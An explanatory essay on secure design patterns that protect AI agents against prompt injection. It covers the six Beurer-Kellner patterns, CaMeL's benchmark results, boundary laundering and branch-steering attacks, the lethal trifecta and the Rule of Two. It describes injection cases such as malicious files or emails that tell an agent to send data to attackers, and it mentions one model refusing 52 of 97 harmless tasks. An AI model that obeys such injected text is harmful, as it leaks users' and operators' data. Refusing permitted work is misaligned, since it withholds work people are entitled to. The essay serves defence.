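# Secure design pattern catalogues for AI agents, and how they fit with OWASP, the NIST AI RMF and MITRE ATLAS

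## What is a secure design pattern for an AI agent, and what other kinds of document surround it?

A secure design pattern is a named, reusable way of building part of a computer system so that a known kind of attack fails or does little harm. Engineers have written such patterns for ordinary software since the 1990s. Since 2025 they have also written them for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as answering email or repairing code. By then the field already had ranked lists of risks, records of attacks, catalogues of safeguards, and handbooks on managing risk. These documents differ in purpose but share much of their vocabulary, so readers easily mistake one kind for another.

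### Agents, tools and injected instructions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as searching a mailbox or sending an email. The model only produces text. The software around it, called scaffolding, detects a tool request in that text, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's next input.

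*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent by the same two parts, a generative model and scaffolding that equips it with tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds memory and planning. It also notes that some agents create further agents to handle sub-tasks, and that designers intend these systems to run without continuous human intervention.

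Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant like this. It reads their inboxes, searches shared files and sends email. The company lets it email anyone, because staff write to all sorts of people.

Most of what this assistant reads is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the agent's operator or user may have written. This makes the assistant vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. A stranger's message might contain a line telling the assistant to find the latest invoices and forward them to an outside address. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A malicious file tells the agent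 to read other files and send their contents to the attacker.

Some writers call an attack "direct" when the user types the injected text and "indirect" when the text arrives in a document or web page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both. Indirect attacks are the main worry for the mail assistant, since anyone who knows an employee's address can attempt one.

### One stream of text

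Mixing data with commands is a mistake older than language models. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, as Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. He finds the same mistake behind many later vulnerabilities, including prompt injection.

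The best-known injection attack is SQL injection, which exploits SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can rewrite the command by typing a fragment of SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with placeholders in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets that text as part of the command.

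No one has found an equivalent for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). All it does is predict the next token, and nothing in that process treats instructions differently from data. In one of his examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. Both measures make the attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary that the software enforces.

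Schneier and David C therefore agree about the cause but disagree about the comparison with SQL injection, which David C calls dangerous. A web developer who treats prompt injection like SQL injection will expect a fix, and David C thinks there may never be one. David C considers the "confused deputy" a better model. This is a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what an attacker gains from confusing it.

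Tests of filters give this advice some support. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the rule-based part of an open-source detector on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of the subtler ones embedded in other content. A second component caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, then none of 20 from an attacker who knew how it worked. These small tests, by an independent researcher on their own software, would be weak evidence alone. But Munirathinam also cites an evaluation by Zhan and colleagues (2025) of eight published defences, in which attackers who adapted to each defence beat it more than half the time.

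If filters miss some injections, the design has to assume that some will reach the model. David C warns that, in the worst case, an attacker who can steer the model can do anything its tools allow. David C also draws a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger cannot send mail from the company's account, so the assistant should not be able to do so while it is reading the stranger's mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the similar principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be *impossible* for that input to trigger a harmful action.

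### What a pattern entry contains

*A Catalog of Security Patterns* (Cordeiro, Vasconcelos and Correia, 2022) traces the idea of a pattern to the architect Christopher Alexander, who in 1977 described a pattern as the core of a solution to a problem that appears in a certain context. In 1994 Erich Gamma and three co-authors, known as the Gang of Four, applied the idea to software. Their definition, quoted in *"Design Patterns" Aren't* (Dominus, 2002), describes the solution as a general arrangement of parts that each developer adapts to a particular case. A pattern is therefore more abstract than code but much more definite than advice.

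*What is a Design Pattern?*, a University of British Columbia lecture slide, reduces the Gang of Four's form to four elements: name, problem, solution and consequences. The Hillside Group's *Gang of Four template* gives the longer version, with separate fields for when the pattern applies, the parts and their duties, implementation pitfalls, known uses and related patterns. Security patterns mostly use a shorter set: context, problem, solution, consequences and related patterns.

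The consequences field matters most because an honest entry states the design's drawbacks and what it leaves exposed, so a reader can compare it with other designs. The related-patterns field also matters, because real systems combine several patterns. The known-uses field is harder to fill in for agents. The Hillside template specifies at least two examples from real systems in different domains, and SER-RSE Bridge's *Term*, a glossary entry on security patterns, calls for a "well-proven generic solution". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their six patterns with ten case studies, which are useful for showing how a designer could apply the patterns but don't document their use in deployed systems.

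Older security patterns never fully met that standard either. The *Systematic Literature Review of Security Pattern Research* covered 240 papers from 1992 to 2017 and found more than 230 distinct patterns in them. When researchers evaluated a pattern at all, they often used only an example or a case study. Fewer than a third of the papers mentioned vulnerabilities or threats, and many did not consider what happens when a developer combines patterns. This last gap matters especially for agents, because an agent that reads mail, keeps a memory and calls other agents will need several patterns at once.

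Security has a second ancestor here, which is older and less specific. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles. They offered them because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws, a situation that has not changed. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides, reproduces the page. Three of the eight bear directly on the mail assistant:

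- Least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs.
- Fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so that an oversight ends in a refusal, which someone will notice.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority, and designers should be suspicious of schemes that save time by remembering an earlier answer.

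Half a century later, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about this kind of remembered access decision. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that decision after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

A principle of this kind gives a designer only a general direction, whereas a pattern specifies which component should hold the send permission and when the agent should lose it.

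The word "pattern" is also used well beyond security. *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) surveys several collections of patterns for building agents, including Andrew Ng's widely read set of four (reflection, tool use, planning and multi-agent collaboration). It criticises some of these as broad strategies without enough structure to implement, and offers twelve of its own, mostly aimed at reliability. A *secure* design pattern is narrower in that it answers a recurring security problem and states its conditions and drawbacks.

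### Five kinds of document

A pattern catalogue is a set of patterns in one format, usually with a description of how they relate to each other. Four other kinds of document surround it, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by the question a reader would use each one to answer.

| Kind of document | The reader's question | What one entry holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern catalogue | How do I build it? | A design, with its conditions and costs | The six patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
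| Risk list | What can go wrong? | A numbered or ranked danger | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications |
| Adversary knowledge base | What do attackers do? | A technique or a recorded attack | MITRE ATLAS |
| Control catalogue | Which safeguards can I require and check? | A single safeguard, or control | NIST SP 800-53 |
| Risk management framework | Who decides, measures and answers for it? | A result the organisation should achieve | NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) |

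OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. MITRE is an American non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government and maintains public records of how attackers behave. NIST appears twice in the table because it publishes both a control catalogue and a risk management framework. People in the field call all of these documents "frameworks", but they also use the word for software packages such as LangChain, which are better described as "agent libraries".

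Some documents combine more than one kind of guidance. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners lists risks and then recommends safeguards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues supplement their patterns with an appendix of best practices, such as running the agent's actions in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) or asking the user to confirm sensitive steps. They separate the two because, in their view, every agent should adopt the best practices as far as it can, whereas a designer chooses among patterns according to what the agent has to do. NIST makes a similar distinction in its list of what organisations already do to protect agents, placing least privilege among established cybersecurity practices and agent design patterns among novel approaches.

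### One fault in five documents

The company's assistant can send email to anyone. Each kind of document would deal with that fault differently.

A pattern catalogue lists designs in which the fault does less damage, not the fault itself. The context is an agent that acts for a user and must read other people's text, and the problem is that this text can steer the agent's use of its send tool. One solution in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' set is to have the agent commit to its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the agent fixes the boss's address as the recipient before it opens the calendar. The catalogue would have to list a gap acknowledged in the paper under consequences, which is that a poisoned calendar entry can still rewrite the body of the email. A related pattern, in which the agent writes a short program instead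 of a list, has the same gap.

A risk list puts the fault under a numbered heading, and probably under more than one. Prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first among the risks to language model applications, supplies the malicious instruction, and the open-ended permission lets that instruction cause a leak. A developer reading the list learns to look for both and may find suggested remedies, but still has to work out the architecture.

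An adversary knowledge base describes the same events from the attacker's side, and mostly records attacks that attackers or researchers have already carried out. For example, someone plants an instruction in a message, the agent reads it, and the agent then uses its unrestricted send tool to send files out of the company. Defenders use such sequences to rehearse attacks and decide what to watch for. David C points out that attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so failed tool calls in the logs can give early warning.

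A control catalogue turns the fault into a requirement, in this case least privilege. The company might apply it by letting the assistant write only to colleagues unless a person approves the message. An auditor can check this by reading the configuration, or by asking the assistant to write to an outside address and seeing whether the message is sent. An email assistant with write access to any inbox, an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, would fail such a check. However, SP 800-53 covers information systems in general, so someone has to translate its wording into settings for an agent. An assistant that passes the check can also still forward the invoices to the wrong colleague.

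The risk management framework covers the people around the assistant. Either someone approved its unrestricted send tool or the tool came as the default. Someone should be measuring how often the assistant writes to outsiders, and reviewing the permission as its duties grow. The Australian guidance describes an invented scenario in which an organisation reviews a procurement agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output, an attacker compromises a minor tool, and payments go through under a trusted identity with audit logs that look legitimate. This could happen without any unusual model failure, because nobody had the job of repeating the review. A named person also has to accept the residual risk, which is what remains after the company has restricted the recipients and redesigned the agent. David C says that perhaps nobody should accept it, in which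 case the task may be a poor use for a language model.

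## How do the patterns against prompt injection work, and what do they guarantee?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their six patterns in June 2025. All six follow from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a "consequential" action, meaning one with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then be unable to call tools that could leak or corrupt data. The rule also covers what the agent writes, because a link in a reply can carry stolen data to an attacker when the user clicks it, and a poisoned summary can mislead the next agent that reads it.

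### Why the patterns give up on general-purpose agents

Most developers want a general-purpose agent that has powerful tools, such as code execution, and reads other people's material while it works. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such an agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection as long as both the agent and its defences rely on current kinds of language model. Better training and filters would make attacks less likely to succeed but would not rule them out. They point to computer vision, where researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from fooling a classifier, and still have no solution. They therefore ask which narrower agents could do useful work now and still resist injection.

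This argument rests on a poor track record, and it would no longer hold if a future model really kept instructions apart from data. But the record has not improved much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences that try to detect malicious input have failed against attackers who adapt to them. It recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program, with limits enforced from outside.

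Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is just as sceptical of filters. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying different inputs until one gets past the filter.

A structural guarantee is a claim that no text arriving by a certain route can cause a certain action. The claim can still be false if the enforcing software has a bug or the designer overlooked a route. But engineers can check it by examining the design, without guessing what attackers will write next.

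### Fixing the actions in advance

The action-selector pattern is the strictest of the six. The model reads the user's request and picks from a fixed list of actions, and it never sees what those actions return. A shop's chatbot built this way might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password. Some actions can have blanks for the model to fill, as in a prepared database query. Text hidden in an order record cannot hijack the model, because the model never reads the record. Someone who controls the request can still make the model pick the wrong action, though only from the list. The pattern rules out most of what people want a language model for, such as summarising an email, though an action-selector could still fetch and display one.

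Plan-then-execute lets the model read the results, but only after it has committed to its actions. For the schedule email described earlier, where the boss is called John Doe, the model writes down two calls before it opens the calendar:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Write an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body still blank.

The software then reads the calendar and passes the contents to the model, which fills in the message body. A stranger might have sent the user an invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward the week's meetings to an outside address. The software will not do this, because the plan contains no such call. The invitation also cannot change the recipient, which is already fixed. But the attacker can put anything in the body, such as a false schedule or a note asking John Doe to approve something he shouldn't.

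The recipient is safe here only because the user named him. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a user who wants to tell their "regular collaborators" about a holiday. The assistant has to work out who these people are from the mailbox, so the list of recipients depends on text that outsiders can write. Replying to the attacker's own email is worse, because a hidden instruction could make the assistant search for extra confidential details and encode them in the reply as invisible characters.

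Plan-then-execute provides what security engineers call control-flow integrity, which means that a program can follow only the paths that a trusted party set beforehand. For an agent, the control flow is the choice and order of its tool calls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security, which concerns the values that go into those calls, such as the body of an email. Plan-then-execute does not protect these values.

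Committing to a plan in advance also makes the agent less flexible, since it cannot add a step when a result calls for one. And a short plan offers little protection if the tools in it are powerful. For example, an assistant for tidying files might commit to two standard commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Instructions in a malicious file could still cause it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

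### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The LLM (large language model) map-reduce pattern is named after a method of splitting a large computation across many machines. In the earlier example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In the "map" step, a separate copy of the model reads each file. Each copy has no dangerous tools and returns only yes or no, depending on whether its file is an invoice. In the "reduce" step, the agent gathers the matching files, and another model writes and sends the email.

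A malicious file can now do little more than cause the system to count it as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by planting a fake invoice. This holds only if the second model attaches the files without reading them. If it reads them to write a covering summary, instructions in the malicious file could influence it too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore require that the reduce step either use no language model or receive only output that has passed a strict check, for instance that it is a number.

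Many tasks can't be divided so cleanly. In one of the case studies, a shopping assistant reduces each product review to fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use". Someone has to choose the categories in advance, and anything in a review that fits none of them is lost.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is the general form of the same idea. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers could carry an injection, so the privileged model gets them only by name. For example, the quarantined model might extract an email address from a document, and ordinary software then stores the address in a variable. The privileged model receives the variable's name, which it can use as the recipient when it calls the email tool. The software fills in the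 address when it sends the email.

No instruction in the document can reach the model that can call the tools. The document can still supply a bad value, which in this example is the recipient. The quarantined model can also add instructions to its drafts aimed at the reader's colleagues or their agents, and if it has access to confidential material, it can hide some of that in the text.

The authors expect the pattern to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since such an assistant should not be taking new instructions from its mail anyway. A coding agent would lose more usefulness. In the safest version they can think of, the agent sees only a rigid description of each outside software library, with method names of at most 30 characters, and none of the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on.

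Code-then-execute goes one step further and has the privileged model write a whole program. For the schedule, it might look like this:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
body = quarantined_model("format this data", schedule)
email.write(body, to="john.doe@company.com")
```

A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle cases that a flat list of calls cannot, such as an unknown number of recipients. It also shows where every value comes from. A poisoned invitation can still rewrite `body`, but other software can now detect that `body` depends on the calendar and act on that dependency.

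### When the user is the attacker

These designs do little against an injection in the user's own request, which can come from a hostile user or from an innocent one who has pasted in text from an attacker's website. The context-minimization pattern addresses this by deleting text from the model's input once it is no longer needed.

Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds wording meant to get a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The system then removes the customer's message, including the wording about the discount, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone.

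The user's prompt is still in the model's context when it writes the search query, so the prompt can influence what the search returns. In a case study of a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets, a user could still steer the search so that it skips the passage on who should not take the drug. The answers also become more stilted, because the user's wording is no longer in the context when the model writes them. A stronger version of the pattern, for a chatbot that relays diagnoses from doctors, also deletes the model's own summary of the patient's symptoms, so the reply cannot respond to anything the patient said.

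### Ten applications on paper

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. For each one, they describe the job and the likely attacker, then start with a naive design and tighten it in stages, commenting on usefulness and security at each stage.

| Application | Where hostile text could come from | Patterns applied |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant on a computer | File contents and names | Action-selector, plan-then-execute, map-reduce, dual LLM |
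| Database question-answering | The question, or the database | Plan-then-execute |
| Email and calendar assistant | Incoming mail and invitations | Plan-then-execute, dual LLM, code-then-execute |
| Customer service chatbot | The customer's message | Action-selector, context-minimization |
| Booking assistant | The user, hotel descriptions, other people's calendar entries | Dual LLM, code-then-execute |
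| Product recommender | Reviews, and the user's message | Map-reduce |
| CV screening | CVs | Map-reduce, dual LLM |
| Medicine leaflet chatbot | The user's message | Context-minimization |
| Diagnosis chatbot | The patient's message | Context-minimization |
| Coding agent | Online documentation and other people's code | Dual LLM |

Which pattern suits an application depends mostly on who might write the hostile text. Context-minimization appears only where the authors worry mainly about the user. The dual LLM pattern covers half the applications listed, and all of those have to read material from outsiders.

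Several applications need more than one pattern because they do more than one job. For CV screening, map-reduce handles the ranking. A separate copy of the model scores each CV, so a hidden instruction in one CV to reject everyone who worked at a certain company doesn't affect other candidates' scores. Recruiters also want a written comparison of the best candidates, which the dual LLM pattern can produce. The privileged model writes a template sentence with blanks, and quarantined models fill in facts such as years of experience. Candidates can still lie about these facts, as they could on any CV.

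Four of the studies discuss asking users to confirm the agent's actions, and three of them identify problems with it. In the file assistant, people would have to approve commands they don't understand. In the database agent, every question and query would add more requests for approval. In the coding agent, a hijacked model could add a malicious package to the code, which the developer might then install when the program fails to compile. The assessment is more favourable for email, where users expect to review what is sent under their name.

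All of this is design analysis. There are no success rates because the authors did not build or attack the ten systems.

### CaMeL and what it costs

The best-known working system of this type is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Debenedetti also co-wrote the pattern catalogue, which cites CaMeL as its example of code-then-execute. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

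1. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and hands any untrusted text to a quarantined model.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of where every value came from and which other values it depends on.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. A policy might forbid an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read that data.

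The last two steps, which CaMeL adds to the basic pattern, address only part of the data flow. John Doe is presumably allowed to see his employee's schedule, so the policy just described would let the poisoned email through. A stricter policy could hold back any email whose body depends on an outsider's text, but it would also block most legitimate calendar summaries.

The original evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, banking, Slack and travel. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, it showed much better security than three lighter defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Their experiments, from October 2026, use newer models and a variant of the benchmark called MultiAgentDojo, in which a coordinating agent assigns work to two to four specialist agents. Shumailov co-wrote both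 papers, so the later experiments are not a fully independent check.

They made 949 attack attempts per model in each configuration. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

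The average is a little misleading because two older models account for nearly all the successful attacks. Flash Lite's figure may be low simply because the model is poor at the tasks, as it completed only 27.8% of them without an attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, so the test cannot show any benefit for that model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models no longer need the patterns, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance. In a large public competition in 2026, where attackers could adapt their methods, they found some successful attacks against every frontier model tested. I also don't think a low attack rate is the real reason to use a design like CaMeL.

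 The argument rests on which text can reach which model, and a benchmark mainly serves to catch mistakes in the implementation.

The loss of usefulness is clearer. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinator directs four specialist agents. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest. They saw the same broad trend on MultiAgentDojo, though their figures for Fable 5 there seem inconsistent. They report that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, but give it a success rate of 69.1% without CaMeL.

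Most of the failures occur because the privileged model has to write its program before it has seen any data. It therefore needs exact documentation of what each tool returns, which the researchers had to add by hand. It also cannot add a step when a result shows that one is needed. Sometimes a specialist agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the program continued with the wrong data.

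All these runs used CaMeL without any security policies, because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies the researchers chose. The figures therefore describe only the control-flow half of the design. They don't measure how much protection a realistic set of policies would add, or how much more work would be lost.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handoff between agents. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction never reached that agent's privileged model or the coordinator's. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated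 the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and emailed the data out.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if a tree of two or more such agents has at least one tool that returns untrusted data, then under mild assumptions some user request will lead one agent to put that data into another's instructions. Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, but it lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. It also inherits a known flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss a dependence when an untrusted value decides which branch of a program runs.

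Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen pose a different problem, because they normally look again after every click. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write one large plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance.

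An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. One of their attacks disguises an advertisement as a cookie banner so that the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, because a policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click at a given position on the screen has no fixed meaning.

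Shell commands are similarly hard to control. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, tests a "CaMeL-style" control that derives a policy from the user's request and uses it to approve or block commands. It found no measurable difference in attack success with and without this control, whereas a model trained to resist injection did measurably better. This is evidence against a policy gate on its own more than against CaMeL, because the test did not include CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptation, but many teams will be tempted to use a policy gate alone in the same way.

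Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, object to fixed plans, at least for general-purpose agents. If a billing service has moved to a new address, an agent that cannot revise its plan will keep failing at the same call. Debugging is even harder with a fixed plan, because each error message determines what to look at next. They note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its policy, so the benchmark makes designs that cannot do this look better than they are.

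They also criticise fixed policies. One CaMeL policy for bank transfers allows a payment only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient may see all the details of the transfer. If a user writes "pay the bill from this address" and the account details are in the bill, the policy would block the payment. But if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and it looks up the price online, a poisoned web page can inflate the amount without breaking the policy. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same request to delete a file can be legitimate or an attack, depending on who made it and why. A rule that ignores these differences will block legitimate work or let attacks through.

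Xiang and colleagues would let the agent change its plan and have another model judge each change. That model would see only a structured description of the change, never the raw text behind it. They accept that this provides no complete guarantee and aim instead to make attacks harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give up the general-purpose agent to keep the guarantee. Their approach looks better for an agent with a predictable job, such as sorting invoices, but it is hard to see how it could work for a debugging agent.

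Tracking where data came from also has a limit. When a model reads several sources at once, nobody can yet tell which of them influenced a given sentence of its output, so the software has to label the output with all of them. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that every value soon carries every label, and the labels no longer help to decide anything.

### Two rules for choosing

Willison's "lethal trifecta" gives designers a quick way to tell whether an agent is dangerous. It names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. Outside communication is the hardest to remove completely, because loading an image from a web address or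 showing the user a link can be enough to send data out.

Willison wrote the rule largely for people who assemble agents from other people's tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to agents, makes this easy, and a single GitHub connector turned out to combine all three capabilities. Willison points out that design patterns don't help these people because they don't control how the agent works inside, so they can only avoid combining the three capabilities.

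Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run on its own, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. The main change from Willison's trifecta is that C includes changing things. An agent that reads a malicious email and deletes a company database has sent nothing to anyone, so it falls outside the trifecta but breaks the Rule of Two.

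Unlike the patterns, the rule permits the combination of A and C, so an agent that has just read hostile text may go on to act. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web, fills in forms, sends requests to arbitrary addresses and changes its plan as it reads. To make this acceptable, Meta runs the browser in a sandbox, without the user's logins and with little private information. Under the patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, if filling in a form is a consequential action, the web page must not be able to trigger it. A hijacked assistant with no secrets can still post spam from the company's network, and Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against the spread of spam.

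The company mail assistant, which has all three properties, shows a second difference. Meta would bring a similar bot within the rule by letting it send new emails only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft, which is much the same restriction as the least-privilege setting described earlier. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues single out internal email as riskier than it looks, because an attacker could use an injected message that looks like an ordinary email from a coworker to get someone to approve a sensitive request or ignore a security alert.

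## What do the broader catalogues contain?

The six prompt-injection patterns arrange the parts of an agent so that hostile text cannot trigger harmful actions. A company that runs a mail assistant also has to decide where the assistant runs, who may give it new tools, how much it may spend, and who switches it off when something goes wrong. Several catalogues cover these broader decisions. Some of their entries describe a design, while others are long lists of safeguards labelled "pattern".

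### Open Security Architecture's five patterns

Open Security Architecture, a project that publishes security designs for architects, assembled the five patterns in its *OSA AI Security Suite* in early 2026. It began with SP-027, its first new pattern in over a decade. The team then compared its work with MITRE ATLAS, the NIST AI RMF, the EU's AI Act and a threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Seven topics each appeared in two or three patterns: prompt injection, shadow AI (systems that staff run without approval), human oversight, trust between agents, the model supply chain, persistent memory and audit logging. The comparison also exposed gaps, and readers had no obvious place to start.

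The team responded by giving each pattern its own question and audience:

- SP-027 covers the security of one agent, including its login credentials, its tools, its logs and its defences against prompt injection.
- SP-047 covers the infrastructure that a company needs to run many agents.
- SP-045 covers governance, such as who approves a model and how the company checks it for bias. Its main readers are security chiefs, lawyers and risk managers.

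SP-048 covers attackers who use AI, for instance to fake an executive's voice, and SP-049 covers security teams that use AI to sort alerts. Open Security Architecture advises an architect with a new AI programme to read SP-045 first, then SP-027 when designing a particular agent, and SP-047 once the business wants a platform for many agents.

This division still leaves some duplication. Defence against prompt injection belongs in SP-027, but SP-047 also requires software to screen every message for such attacks. Both also cover human oversight. Other boundaries are clearer, with SP-027 dealing with each agent's keys and SP-047 with what one agent may pass to another. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, since a single malicious email can cause one agent to misuse its tools and then spread to other agents on the same platform.

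### Inside SP-047

*Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) sets out SP-047 in full. The "frameworks" in the title are agent libraries such as LangChain and CrewAI. The pattern is for companies that build their own agents and connect them to databases, email or code. A company that only uses a finished product, such as Microsoft Copilot, can leave this infrastructure to the supplier.

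The summary mentions seven areas, but the text covers eight. For each area, the text cites numbered controls from NIST SP 800-53 and divides the work among a developer, an architect and a business owner, who is responsible for the activity the agent supports.

| Area | NIST controls | Developer | Architect | Business owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | SC-07, CM-07, SC-39, AC-06 | Builds the sealed-off environment | Chooses how strong the isolation is and what agents can reach | No direct duty |
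| Tool registry | CM-08, CM-03, SA-04, SA-11, AC-03 | Documents and tests each tool | Rates tools and decides which agents may use them | Approves access to business systems and data |
| Guardrails | SI-10, AC-04, CM-02, SC-07 | Codes the rules and tries to break them | Decides where the checks go | Decides what agents must never do |
| Retrieval | SC-28, AC-04, SI-10, CM-08 | Builds the document filters | Designs the access rules | Classifies the documents |
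| Trust between agents | AC-04, AC-05, IA-04, AU-03 | Authenticates agents and logs delegation | Sets the rules for inheriting permissions | Approves high-risk delegation |
| Cost and autonomy | AC-06, AU-02, PM-09, CA-07 | Builds budgets and circuit breakers | Sets limits for each class of agent | Decides what agents may do alone and how much they may spend |
| Lifecycle | CM-03, CM-04, SA-11, RA-03, CM-02 | Tests agents and retires them | Sets the conditions for release | Signs off new capabilities |
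| Incident response | IR-04, IR-06, IR-01, SI-04 | Builds the kill switch | Designs the procedure | Defines which failures the company must report |

The letters in each code identify a family of controls. AC-06, for example, is least privilege, from the access control family. Aurelius and Vitruvius partly adapt these general controls to agents. Under AC-06, they require that an agent run without administrator rights, that its access tokens expire after each session, and that it make only a limited number of calls to outside services. The limit on calls fits the control less well, because AC-06 concerns access, and an auditor might not accept it as evidence of least privilege.

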